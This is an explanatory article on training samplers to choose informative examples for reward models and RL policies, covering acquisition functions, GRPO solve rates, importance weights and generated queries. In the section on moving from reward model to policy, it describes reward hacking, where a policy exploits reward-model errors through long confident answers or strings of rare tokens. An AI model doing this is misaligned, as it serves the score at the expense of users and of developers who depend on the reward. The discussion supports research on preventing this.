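# Training a Model to Choose Informative Examples for a Reward or Policy Learner

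## What does it mean to train one model to choose another's training examples?

Most machine-learning systems learn from whatever examples are available, or from a random sample of them. Active learning is the branch of machine learning in which a procedure chooses the examples, usually because labeling each one takes time or money. For example, *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) reports that marking up a speech recording word by word can take ten times as long as the recording itself, and marking up its individual sounds can take 400 times as long. The survey illustrates the potential benefit of active learning with a toy problem of 400 points in two overlapping clouds. A classifier that learns from 30 random points gets 70% of the rest right, compared with 90% for one that learns from 30 points near its own dividing line.

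In that toy problem, a simple formula picks the examples. A second model can pick them instead, and we can train it to get better at finding examples that help the first. This setup has three roles. The learner is the model the examples are meant to improve. It may be a reward model, which predicts how good people will find a response, or a policy, which acts or answers. The sampler picks or writes the examples. The labeller supplies the correct answer or judgement, and may be a person, a stronger model or a program.

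### Once round the loop

Suppose a company wants a reward model for its chat assistant and can pay for 1,000 human comparisons. In each comparison, a person reads a prompt and two responses and says which response is better. This budget is small compared with the reward-model data for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) puts at 33,000 prompts. The company has logged 50,000 prompts, and its assistant has written four responses to each. Four responses make six pairs, so there are 300,000 possible comparisons, and the company can pay for only one in 300.

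The company starts with 200 random pairs, because a sampler that relies on the learner's predictions can't choose usefully until the learner has had some training. Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *From Selection to Generation*, call this the cold start problem and note that a language model can supply the first labels. After the first 200 pairs, the company has enough money for eight rounds. In each round, the sampler proposes 100 pairs, people label them, the company retrains the reward model on all the labels so far, and the sampler uses the retrained model to rescore the remaining pairs.

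Repeating the selection each round matters because a pair that the reward model could not order in round one may be easy by round three. A sampler that ranked all 300,000 pairs only once at the start would fill its later rounds with pairs the reward model can already order. In a batch, the 100 top-ranked pairs may be 100 versions of the same question, so many samplers also weigh how much a candidate differs from the examples that already have labels.

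### What a comparison teaches a reward model

A reward model gives each response a single number, r. People supply only choices between two responses, so training needs a link between choices and numbers. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 points gives 0.88. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. Training makes the observed choices more probable by minimising −log P(chosen beats rejected) over all labelled pairs.

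The formula also shows why some comparisons change the model more than others. Each label pushes the score difference by an amount proportional to 1 − P, where P is the probability the model had given to the response the person chose. 1 − P is 0.12 if the model had scored that response 2 points above the other, and 0.88 if it had scored it 2 points below. The sampler must pick the pair before the person chooses, so it needs an estimate of the pair's usefulness, which the literature calls an acquisition function.

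### From the reward model to the policy

Once the company has a reward model, it can train the assistant by reinforcement learning. The assistant, now called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes this as separating what to achieve from how to achieve it. People don't have to rate every response, because a reward model trained on a thousand human judgements can score millions of responses automatically.

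They can also lead to millions of mistakes. A strongly optimised policy tends to find responses that the reward model overrates, such as long, confident but unhelpful answers, or strings of rare tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) that happen to raise the score. This is called reward hacking, and Lambert describes a 2022 experiment that measured it. Bai and colleagues split a preference dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against one of the models. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that model stopped carrying over to the other.

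The standard brake is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The policy maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(policy's probability) − log(starting model's probability) over responses that the policy itself writes. A response that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start contributes log 10, or about 2.3. With β at 0.1, such a response has to earn 0.23 of extra reward to pay for itself. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model had some human guidance. It does nothing to correct the reward model's errors.

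For a reward model, labels are scarce, and the errors that matter most are those a policy will later exploit. A good sampler would use the 1,000 comparisons to target those errors. These errors change as the policy changes and produces new kinds of responses, so comparisons that covered the old policy well may be of little use for the new one.

A policy that learns from checkable tasks, such as mathematics problems with known answers, presents the sampler with a different shortage. A program marks the answers at almost no cost, and the expense lies in computing the attempts. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, makes the issue easy to see. For each task the policy writes a group of answers, say 16. Each answer i receives a reward r_i, here 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and then an advantage:

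A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, with a cap on how far a single update can move the probabilities. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the policy learns nothing and the computing is wasted. Lambert lists at least six projects that filter their tasks beforehand for this reason. Many of them keep only tasks that the starting model solves 20 to 80% of the time. Many also drop the drift penalty, since a program that checks answers is harder to exploit than a reward model and the policy benefits from room to explore.

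GRPO also does some weighting, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A right answer gets an advantage of nearly 4 if it is the only one among 16, but only about 1 if half the answers are right. Some researchers regard this as a bias and remove the division. Lambert points out that the lone successes may be the cases worth learning from.

The split between scarce labels and scarce computing is not clean. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) deals with policies whose tasks have checkable answers that someone must first pay to obtain, and chooses during training which answers to buy. Still, what counts as a good example depends on the type of learner, as two recent papers on preference data show. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) selects pairs with nearly tied rewards for labelling, because these are the most ambiguous for a reward model.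 In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) introduce two methods that favour pairs with a large predicted gap in quality, because such pairs give a good signal for fine-tuning. These approaches don't necessarily conflict, because a pair that would make a reward model's scores more accurate need not be the pair that best shows a policy what to imitate.

### Where the examples come from

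The company in the example uses pool-based selection, which draws on a fixed collection of real prompts and responses. A close relative, stream-based selection, takes real examples one at a time as they arrive and immediately decides whether to pay for a label. Both methods use real examples, so a person can probably make sense of every query. But the pool limits which errors can be found. If no logged prompt touches on medication doses, even a clever ranking won't reveal the reward model's errors about them.

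Query synthesis removes that limit by generating new examples. The sampler could write a prompt about doses together with two answers that differ only in one number. But most of what it could write is useless. A 28 by 28 pixel greyscale image with 256 shades can take 256^784 forms, nearly all of which look like static. The few that show a plausible handwritten digit occupy a tiny region, within which small changes, such as a thicker stroke or a slight tilt, lead from one plausible digit to another. Researchers call such a region the data manifold, after the mathematical term for a smooth surface inside a larger space. Similarly, twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about 10^94 sequences, almost all of them gibberish. But text has a manifold only in a looser sense, because a sentence can't be varied smoothly the way an image can. In practice, the data manifold means the inputs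 to which a model of the data assigns high probability.

A model that synthesises queries can easily produce ones that people cannot label. Settles recounts how Baum and Lang, in 1992, had a neural network generate handwritten characters for people to label. Many of the images were hybrids of several characters and showed no recognisable symbol. A classifier that is uncertain between two characters may well be most uncertain about a blend of them, but the labeller has no right answer to give. The equivalent for a chat assistant would be two responses made of rare tokens, which might expose a real flaw in the reward model but give a person no basis for choosing between them.

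The trouble depends on who or what does the labelling. Settles also describes a "robot scientist" that King and colleagues built in 2004 to study yeast. It designed its own experiments, each combining a yeast mutant with a growth medium, and ran them with a laboratory robot. The label was whether the yeast thrived, and an experiment gives a result however strange the combination. Choosing experiments this way cut the cost of materials a hundredfold compared with choosing them at random, and threefold compared with always running the cheapest.

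Tasks that a program can check work in much the same way. The sampler writes a programming exercise with tests, or a mathematical statement for a proof checker, and the policy attempts it. Papers often call the sampler the proposer and the policy the solver. Labels now take little effort to produce, and a strange task is not harmful in itself, so the main concerns are whether the task is valid and whether its difficulty suits the solver.

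Practical systems mix these settings. *CoAct* (2026) builds preference pairs from the language model's own answers, using how consistent the answers are with one another as a guide to quality. It divides a limited labelling budget between consistent and inconsistent cases, has the labeller reverse any pair ranked in the wrong order, and then uses the labelled pairs to generate new instructions within the model's ability.

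### Rules, learned selection and adversaries

A sampler can be a fixed rule. For example, the company might train five reward models and always ask about the pairs on which their predictions differ most. The choices change from round to round because the reward models change, but the rule does not improve. Even if disagreement is a poor guide to which examples help, the rule will keep selecting pairs that way. Xia and colleagues survey several approaches, including a more flexible one in which a general-purpose language model is asked to pick the most useful examples. That model also stays the same unless someone trains it for the job.

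A learned selection policy is trained with a reward that measures the learner's progress, such as how much its accuracy on a held-out set rises after it trains on the examples the policy chose. This reward is close to what the company wants, but measuring it takes a lot of compute because each update to the policy requires at least some training of the learner.

An adversarial sampler looks for examples that the learner gets wrong, which is an easier goal to check. For the company's reward model, it might write responses that score highly but that people judge to be bad. Checking whether it has succeeded takes one pass through the reward model and one human judgement. But the learner can get an example wrong without having anything useful to learn from it. The question may have no answer, the labeller may have made a mistake, or the case may be so rare that fixing it changes nothing a user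 would notice. The sampler is rewarded in all of these cases unless something in its training rules them out.

### Angluin's queries and Christiano's posts

Learners that ask questions had a formal theory by the 1980s. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) studies a learner that must identify an unknown set. In a membership query, the learner names any item, and an oracle, which acts as the labeller, replies whether the item belongs to the set. In Angluin's example, the set contains every pair of poker hands in which the first beats the second, so the learner deals two hands and asks whether the first wins. In an equivalence query, the learner guesses the whole set, and the oracle returns a counterexample if the guess is wrong. An adversarial sampler has to search for such counterexamples itself.

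Angluin also showed that being free to choose questions can help very little. If the unknown set contains a single binary string of length n, a learner limited to membership queries may need 2^n − 1 of them (over a million for n = 20), because each "no" rules out only one string. If the learner only has to be approximately right, with high probability, on examples from a fixed distribution, a number of random labelled examples that grows linearly with n is enough. The second task is easier, so the comparison doesn't establish that random sampling is better, but it does show that the benefit of choosing depends on how much each answer can rule out. Angluin also anticipated the problem of realism, remarking that a system learning to read X-rays might have difficulty generating a simulated one with the features it needed to ask about.

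Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, came to the subject because human oversight is expensive. In *Efficient feedback*, an undated post on the website Arbital, he observed that ratings of one system's answers do not carry over well to the next system, or even to the same system after more training, so people must keep providing new feedback. He suggested training an evaluator to predict people's ratings while the answering system trains against it, and directing human attention to the cases most likely to be informative. He also saw an advantage in comparisons over absolute scores, which would need constant adjustment as the answers improved. In his related proposal, semi-supervised reinforcement learning, an agent gets feedback on only some of its experiences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) dates that proposal to 2016.

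Another of his posts, Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, argues for random choice. People label a random subset of the system's decisions, drawn only after the system has made them. As long as the system cannot predict which decisions will be drawn, its training data cannot differ noticeably from the data it meets in use, so good behaviour on the first implies good behaviour on the second. Christiano thought most situations required less than this. A company that lets a sampler pick its comparisons gives up the guarantee, and its labelled pairs no longer show how accurate the reward model is on ordinary conversations. It could set aside 100 random pairs to measure that, which would use a tenth of its budget.

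## What makes a training example useful?

A sampler has to compare candidates before anyone has labelled them. The ideal basis for the comparison is the value of information, which is the improvement the learner can expect from a label, minus what the label costs:

value(x) = L(D) − average over possible labels y of L(D plus (x, y)) − cost

D is the data labelled so far. L is the learner's average error on the inputs it will receive in use, after training on the data in brackets.

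The company from the previous section has 300,000 possible comparisons and can pay for 1,000. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so computing this value for all of them would mean training about 600,000 reward models in each round. Roy and McCallum proposed a score of this kind in 2001. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues point out in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) that the retraining for such scores can take an extremely large amount of computation.

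Faster computers would not remove the difficulty, because L depends on people's judgements of conversations that no one has labelled. The chance of each outcome has to come from the reward model, whose errors are the reason for buying labels. The value of a label also depends on the rest of the batch, since a second copy of the same question adds little. The company wants a better assistant, so a more accurate reward model is only a step towards its goal. Some trained samplers estimate a label's value by measuring the learner's progress or comparing gradients, but most acquisition functions use something easier to calculate.

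### Entropy and disagreement

The cheapest stand-in is the learner's own uncertainty. If the reward model gives probability p to a person preferring answer A over answer B, its predictive entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy of a model's prediction about which of two answers a person will prefer is 1 bit when the model gives each answer a probability of 0.5, about 0.47 bits when it gives one answer 0.9, and 0 when it is certain. But a prediction of 0.5 can have two causes. The model may not have learnt enough to tell the answers apart, in which case a label would help. Or people may be evenly split, in which case one more person's choice would teach the model almost nothing.

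Training several models separately helps to distinguish these cases. The usual score is BALD, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement, which Houlsby and colleagues popularised in 2011:

BALD(x) = H(average prediction) − average of H(each model's prediction)

Suppose the company trains two reward models and considers them equally likely to be right. The table gives their predictions for two pairs of answers, with entropies in bits.

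| Pair | Model 1 | Model 2 | Entropy of average prediction | Average of the two entropies | BALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models disagree | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Both predict a toss-up | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

BALD measures how much a label is expected to reduce uncertainty about which model is right, which is the mutual information between the label and the right model's identity. On the disputed pair, a vote for A moves the odds on model 1 from even to 9 to 1. This reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the label supplies 0.53 bits of information. On the other pair, both models gave the two answers equal probability, so the odds stay even whichever answer the person chooses.

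Entropy gives the two pairs the same score. In a pool with many toss-ups, a sampler that relies on entropy alone will keep requesting labels for them. The labels can't make a toss-up predictable, so these pairs will still score high in the next round. BALD avoids this problem, but it is also zero where all the models are confident and wrong in the same way, and a policy may well find such errors.

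### Which predictions matter

A label can also show which model is right without affecting anything a user will see. The two reward models might disagree about answers on medieval heraldry but agree on every subject customers raise. BALD would still score the heraldry label at 0.53 bits.

Bickford Smith and colleagues propose the expected predictive information gain (EPIG), which counts only information about predictions that matter. The sampler draws inputs x* from a target distribution, such as the company's real conversations, and asks how much the candidate's label y would reduce the uncertainty about the unknown label y* of each one:

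EPIG(x) = average over x* and y of [H(y* given x*) − H(y* given x*, x and y)]

In the disputed-pair example, if the two models also predict 0.9 and 0.1 on a target conversation, in the same order, the label gives 0.32 bits of information about that conversation. If the models agree on the target conversation, the label gives none. EPIG averages over target conversations, so it is 0.032 bits when only a tenth of them are of the disputed kind. With K models and M target inputs, scoring a candidate for classification takes roughly M × K calculations, compared with K for BALD, but requires no retraining. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) traces the idea behind EPIG to a 1992 proposal by the physicist David MacKay.

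The choice of target makes a large difference. In a test on two-dimensional points with a budget of 50 labels, Bickford Smith and colleagues found that BALD did much worse than random selection when the pool held 100,000 points. BALD got worse as the pool grew because it favoured points far from all the others, and larger pools contain more of them. EPIG did not have this problem. Its lead over BALD on images of handwritten digits was greatest when the task was to recognise only 1s and 7s but the pool contained all ten digits. EPIG still did well when the researchers drew its target inputs from the pool, which suggests that the company would not need an exact description of its future conversations.

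Some models now make it possible to calculate a label's effect almost directly. *When, Where, How* (2026) applies EPIG to models for tabular data that learn from labelled examples in their input, without any change to their parameters. The sampler can therefore add a candidate to the input with each possible label in turn and measure how the predictions change. A target's score is zero exactly when no possible label would change its prediction. This method avoids retraining, but the probability of each label still comes from the model itself.

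With preference data, a sampler can have the even narrower goal of learning which of two answers is better. Suppose a reward model scores A above B by 3 points, give or take 2, and C above D by 0.2 points, give or take 0.5. The estimate for A and B is less precise, but its whole range is above zero, so we can be fairly confident that A is better. The range for C and D includes zero, so C could be worse than D. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* uses this reasoning to choose pairs like C and D for labeling, whereas older designs would choose the pair with the widest range. This approach suits a company that needs correct rankings. If the policy's training also depends on how far ahead A is, the imprecision in that estimate may matter too.

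### Outliers, rare and common

One simple defence against strange inputs is to multiply an uncertainty score by an estimate of how common each input is. Mehrjou, Khodabandeh and Mori (2018), in *Distribution Aware Active Learning*, use

score(x) = uncertainty(x) × q(x)^β

where q is the probability that a model of the data gives to x, and β sets how much this counts. At β = 0 the sampler ignores q. In one experiment they start β at 4 and multiply it by 0.9 each round, so the early queries are typical examples and the later ones lie closer to the classifier's dividing line. Their method was more robust than plain uncertainty sampling on a pool of digits in which irrelevant images outnumbered relevant ones two to one.

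Rare examples can still be relevant, however. An unusual question about a drug may depend on the same principle as a hundred ordinary ones, so its label could help the model with all of them. EPIG can account for that connection, but a density score lowers the question's rank because it is unusual.

Density also fails when the unhelpful examples are common. Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, tested eight active-learning methods with five models on four datasets of questions about images. The methods did little or no better than random choice, and sometimes did worse. The models could hardly learn 25 to 30% of the training examples. Many of these questions required the model to read text in the picture or know something the picture did not show. The active-learning methods chose many of these examples early on because the models remained uncertain about them.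 BALD chose them too, so subtracting average entropy does not fully prevent the selection of unlearnable examples.

When the researchers removed half the pool, mostly these questions, active learning became up to two or three times as label-efficient as random choice. This is good evidence that the questions caused the failure. The company couldn't use the same method, though, because identifying the questions required training on labels for the whole pool.

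### Loss that training can remove

Once labels exist, a second model can help to separate hard examples from hopeless ones. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, consider a learner with more labelled data than it has time to train on. Their score, RHO-LOSS, is

RHO-LOSS(x, y) = loss of the current learner on (x, y) − loss on (x, y) of a model trained only on held-out data

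Loss here is −log of the probability a model gives to the example's label. RHO-LOSS takes the learner's loss and subtracts the irreducible loss, a second model's estimate of the error that would remain even after good training. Suppose the learner's loss is 3.0 on a mislabelled photograph and 1.5 on an unfamiliar but clear one, and the second model's losses are 2.9 and 0.3. A sampler that picks the highest loss would take the mislabelled photograph, but RHO-LOSS scores it 0.1 and the clear one 1.2. A photograph that the learner already classifies well also scores close to zero, because its loss is low.

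The formula comes from the value-of-information ideal. By Bayes' rule, an example improves predictions on a held-out set by as much as the held-out set improves the prediction of that example's label. The sampler can therefore train once on the held-out set and check each candidate, instead of training on each candidate and checking the held-out set. Mindermann and colleagues simplify further by replacing an ensemble with a single network and using a small second model that they never update. With all these shortcuts, the score's rank correlation with a much more faithful version was 0.51, so it keeps only part of the original ordering.

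RHO-LOSS still helped on noisy data. On Clothing-1M, a million clothing photographs from the web with unreliable labels, a standard network reached 69% accuracy after 2 passes through the data with RHO-LOSS, compared with 30 passes with random selection. The researchers also corrupted 10% of the labels in CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Final accuracy was then 4% when selecting the examples with the highest loss, 50% with random selection and 60% with RHO-LOSS.

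The advantage did not carry over to language-model pre-training in Kaddour, Key and colleagues' *No Train No Gain* (2023). They gave every method the same computing time, including scoring time. After 6 hours, the language model BERT averaged 75.7 on a set of language tasks with RHO-LOSS and 77.1 with ordinary training. After 24 hours the scores were 77.8 and 78.3, a gap within the noise. Scoring takes much of the computing. Mindermann and colleagues pick one example in ten, and by their formula scoring the ten takes over three times as much computing as training on the one, although many machines can share the scoring. But Kaddour and colleagues found no advantage even when they did not count scoring time. RHO-LOSS probably helps less when few labels are wrong and little of the data is redundant.

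The company could use RHO-LOSS to choose which of its labeled comparisons to train on more, but not which new comparisons to buy, because the formula requires each comparison's label.

### Solve rates

The solve rate, s, is the easiest quantity to measure for a policy that learns from checkable tasks. As the previous section showed, GRPO gives every attempt in a group an advantage of zero when they all succeed or all fail. The update multiplies each attempt's gradient, the direction that would make the attempt more likely, by its advantage, so such a task changes the policy only through the drift penalty, if there is one.

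The advantages also give a score for the tasks in between. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a success has an advantage of 1 − s and a failure has −s. The average squared advantage is

s(1 − s)² + (1 − s)s² = s(1 − s)

*Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training* (2026) ranks tasks by this quantity. The failure rate, 1 − s, seems like a natural alternative. The table compares the two and also shows the chance that a group of eight attempts contains both successes and failures, which is 1 − s⁸ − (1 − s)⁸.

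| Solve rate s | s(1 − s) | 1 − s | Chance of a mixed group of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.57 |

Ranking tasks by the policy's failure rate puts impossible tasks at the top, including those with a wrong answer key. Ranking by the variance s(1 − s), where s is the policy's success rate, puts them at the bottom, along with tasks the policy has mastered. Regret, which compares the policy with the best achievable result, also discounts impossible tasks.

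The best score depends on the details of the algorithm. Standard GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. According to *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026), this makes their total size proportional to the square root of s(1 − s), where s is the solve rate. A task with a solve rate of 0.1 then gets 60% as much signal as one at 0.5, compared with 36% without the division. *ThinkPrior* (2026) instead scores tasks by the chance that a group contains both successes and failures, because after the division a group with one success has as much total squared advantage as an evenly split one. In *DRIFT* (2026), at least 83.2% of groups are mixed in this way when the solve rate is between 0.2 and 0.8, which supports the common practice of keeping tasks in that range.

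A rare success can also be misleading. *Boosting Process-Correct CoT Reasoning by Modeling Solvability of Multiple-Choice QA* (2025) reports that the only right answer in a group of attempts at a multiple-choice question often comes from faulty reasoning, yet GRPO gives it the largest advantage. In experiments where each question came with an answer known to be correct, the paper does use the share of wrong answers, 1 − s, as the chance that a question provides new information. Failure rate makes more sense there because the policy has a success to learn from.

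A task with a solve rate of zero may still be useful for training, even though this algorithm can't learn from it at present. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) gives the policy the opening of a reference solution and adjusts its length, since a longer opening usually raises the solve rate. Making these tasks solvable may be worth the effort. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that test performance was lower when the policy never solved a higher share of problems during training, although this correlation doesn't show which caused which.

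Solve rates also change as the policy learns, and a few attempts give only a rough estimate. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent System Search via Active Substructure-Aware Policy Optimization*, trained a policy to assemble teams of language-model agents on 210 mathematics problems. Over six passes with uniform selection, the policy solved 42.9% of the problems every time, 25.7% never and 31.4% some of the time. Their sampler keeps a probability distribution over each problem's solve rate and gradually discounts old attempts. It then draws a solve rate s from the distribution and weights the problem by s(1 − s). A problem with three failures and no success still gets an average weight of about 0.13, compared with 0.17 for an untried one, so a few unlucky failures do not exclude it.

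With this sampler, accuracy on the 210 problems reached 74.3%, against 59.5% without it. On the problems that the policy had never solved in the first three passes, accuracy rose from 8.7% to 34.8%. Part of that gain may come from the method's separate practice of making extra attempts at unsolved problems. All these scores are on the training problems, so they show faster learning of that set but not how much of that learning transfers to other problems.

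### Behaviour the policy no longer shows

When a reward model guides a policy, its target distribution keeps changing. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, offer this as an explanation for a puzzling result. Asking people about the behaviours that most divide an ensemble often trains a policy hardly better than asking about random ones.

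In the simplest experiment, an agent has to cross a square to reach a goal. The reward models' predictions differed most for stretches of movement outside the area that the agent's current policy covered. Labels for those stretches may have improved the reward model overall, but they gave the agent little guidance on its next steps. When the queries covered only recent movements, the agent learnt faster, even though the learned reward did not match the true reward everywhere. In simulated walking tasks, drawing 20% or 50% of the queries from the agent's whole history made performance worse.

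Queries drawn from the policy's current behaviour may miss errors that it will exploit later, since those errors may lie in behaviour it does not show yet. How much this matters depends on whether labelling continues. In Hu and colleagues' setting, when the policy's behaviour changes, the next queries cover the new behaviour. A company that labels 1,000 pairs and then optimises its assistant for months has no such correction, so it has more reason to use some labels on behaviour the policy could develop later.

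### Correcting for what the sampler chose

Any sampler that favours some inputs distorts the picture of how often things happen. The standard correction is the importance weight. Let p(x) be the probability of an input in ordinary use, q(x) the probability that the sampler picks it, and f(x) the loss on it. The average loss in ordinary use is

Σ p(x) f(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × f(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the sampler's picks, with each loss multiplied by w(x) = p(x)/q(x). With this weight, the result equals the average loss under p even though the sampler draws from q, as long as q(x) is above zero wherever p(x) f(x) is.

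Suppose an assistant fails on 1 input in 10,000. A random sample of 1,000 labelled inputs contains 0.1 failures on average, and about nine in ten such samples contain none. Now suppose a sampler raises the failure rate among its picks to 1 in 100, without favouring some failures over others. It finds 10 failures on average, and each gets a weight of (1/10,000)/(1/100) = 1/100 to correct for the oversampling. The weighted failures add up to 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. The typical error of this estimate is about a third of the true rate, compared with about three times the true rate for the random sample. Random sampling would need around 100,000 labels to be as precise.

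This arithmetic gives one reason for adversarial training to favour the worst cases over the best or most typical ones. Adversarial training uses a mixture of random cases and cases chosen because the model might do something especially bad in them. The argument is that training should push the model in a direction that reflects its overall value as accurately as possible. If one catastrophe does as much harm as a million ordinary successes do good, catastrophes on 1 input in 10,000 outweigh everything else the model does. Yet most random samples of 1,000 inputs would contain none. Picking likely catastrophes more often makes the estimate of the model's overall value more precise.

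The case therefore depends on the worst outcomes being far more extreme than the best. Where an exceptionally good action is available, such as reporting another AI system's plan to cause serious harm, the same reasoning also favours training on those situations more often. If the developer leaves out the weights, the objective changes, and failures in the example above would count about 100 times as much as they do in ordinary use. A developer may want that extra caution, but should choose it deliberately.

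Weights are harder to apply to pool-based selection. A sampler that always takes the top-ranked pair gives every other pair a probability of zero, and no weight can make up for pairs it could never have picked. Even with some randomness, p/q is not quite right, because each pick leaves the pool and changes the chances for the rest. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derive a weight that allows for this. If the sampler picks M items in total from a pool of N, and picks its m-th item with probability q_m, that item's weight is

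v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1) q_m) − 1]

Under random selection, q_m is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. Suppose the company picks 1,000 pairs from 300,000. If its sampler is ten times as likely as random selection to choose a particular pair first, that pair's weight is about 0.1.

Farquhar and colleagues also prove that the best sampler for measuring average loss picks items in proportion to their loss. A similar rule, which always takes the examples with the highest loss, worked badly for choosing training data in the noisy-label experiments of Mindermann and colleagues. Both results can hold because a mislabelled example counts towards the measured loss, but a model shouldn't learn it.

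The correction does not always improve training. Farquhar and colleagues found that it helped substantially for linear regression, where a straight line can't fit each point separately and the unusual points would otherwise pull the whole line towards them. For neural networks classifying small images, it made the results slightly worse or left them much the same. They attribute this to two errors that partly cancel out. A flexible network fits its training examples too closely, so its training loss is lower than its loss on new data. Active selection picks hard examples, which raises the training loss. The correction removes only the error from active selection, so the training loss is still too low.

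By that reasoning, a company with a large reward model and only 1,000 comparisons should probably train on them without weights, although the networks in these experiments were tiny by comparison. In evaluation, however, weights do little harm and usually help, as long as the model has not yet trained on the labels. Each new batch of 100 comparisons meets that condition until the next retraining. If the sampler picks comparisons at random and records the probability of each pick, the company can use the batch to estimate the current reward model's accuracy and then train on it.

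## How can generated examples stay realistic enough to label?

Baum and Lang's 1992 handwriting experiment failed because people could not reliably label the images the learner generated. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) describes a typical query as a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7, which people labeled very inconsistently.

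Query learning had worked well in Baum and Lang's earlier tests, which used artificial functions for which a program could compute the right answer to any query. On the larger problems, ordinary training got stuck after 150 hours of computing, with networks that fit only 90% of the training data.

Such an algorithm can produce blurs when it searches for the border between two classes. For example, it can blend an image of a 5 equally with an image of a 7 and ask which digit the blend shows. If the answer is 5, the border lies nearer the 7, so the next query is a blend with more of the 7 in it. Ten correct answers locate the border to within about a thousandth of the distance between the two images. But an equal blend of two digits looks like a double exposure, and one wrong answer sends all later queries to the wrong part of the line between the two images.

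Any sampler that maximises a score over all possible inputs can produce examples too unrealistic to label. If the company's sampler can write any text, the search tends to drift towards text unlike any conversation, because no training data has pushed the reward models to agree there. Their disagreement may mean that a label would be useful for training, or that the question has no right answer.

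Asking people to label examples they can't identify can be expensive. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2023) warn in *A comprehensive survey on deep active learning in medical image analysis* that people may be unable to identify generated images. They also note that a radiologist needs about an hour to outline the brain tumours in one patient's scans, and that the median American radiologist earns $219 an hour.

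Letting the labeller decline to answer partly solves this problem. Angluin and colleagues study a learner whose labeller may reply "I don't know", and they count the learner as correct however it classifies those inputs. If nobody can tell whether a blur is a 5 or a 7, it hardly matters what the classifier calls it. They prove that some classes of logical rules remain efficiently learnable even if an adversary chooses which inputs get this reply, as long as the learner may take more time when there are more such inputs. Wrong answers are at least as hard to handle, and for one class of rules, the number of queries needed with wrong answers grows faster than any polynomial in the number needed with "I don't know" replies. The company should therefore give its labellers a "can't tell" button, although each use of it still uses up one of the 1,000 comparisons.

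### Searching a generator's inputs

A sampler can also avoid most nonsense by building its queries with a model that has learned to produce realistic examples. A generative adversarial network (GAN) contains two such opponents. The generator G turns a list of random numbers, z, into an image, and the discriminator D estimates the probability that an image is real. They train on the same quantity, which D tries to raise and G tries to lower:

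average of log D(x) over real images x + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over random z

If training goes well, a random z gives an image that could pass for a real one. Zhu and Bento (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Active Learning*, use this in a method called GAAL. Their learner is a linear classifier, which computes w · φ(x) + b from an image's features φ(x) and decides by the sign. The sampler looks for the z that minimises

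|w · φ(G(z)) + b|

This quantity is zero on the classifier's decision boundary. The search changes z rather than the pixels directly, so the generator can produce every query.

Zhu and Bento first train the generator on all the unlabelled images and then keep it fixed. They label 50 random images and train the classifier on them. In each round, they generate 10 new images by gradient descent on z, restarting it from time to time to find different solutions. After people label these images, they retrain the classifier and repeat the search with the new dividing line.

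The first test was to tell 5s from 7s. The generator learned from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the test images came from USPS, which has somewhat different handwriting. A classifier trained on all 11,000 labelled MNIST images got 70.44% of the USPS images right. GAAL passed that figure with 350 labels, though this is less impressive because more MNIST labels did not reliably improve accuracy on USPS. In a separate comparison, Zhu and Bento report 72% for ordinary training on 5,000 images.

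When the test images also came from MNIST, GAAL's accuracy began to fall after about 100 labels. Zhu and Bento suspect that GAAL was generating near-duplicates. If the dividing line between classes barely moves between rounds, the search can keep producing almost the same image. A sampler that draws from a pool eventually uses up the images near the line and has to choose ones farther away. In the USPS test, a round of random selection after every five rounds of GAAL worked better than either method alone, which fits this explanation.

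Mayer and Timofte (2018), in *Adversarial Sampling for Active Learning*, offer another explanation. They repeated the MNIST experiment with a better generator and found that GAAL beat random selection at first, then declined after about 350 labels. They attribute the decline to generated images that people could not label reliably. Their own method, which has people label real images instead, performed nearly as well as ordinary uncertainty sampling on the same task. But it also never picks the same image twice, so its success doesn't show which explanation is right, and both may be.

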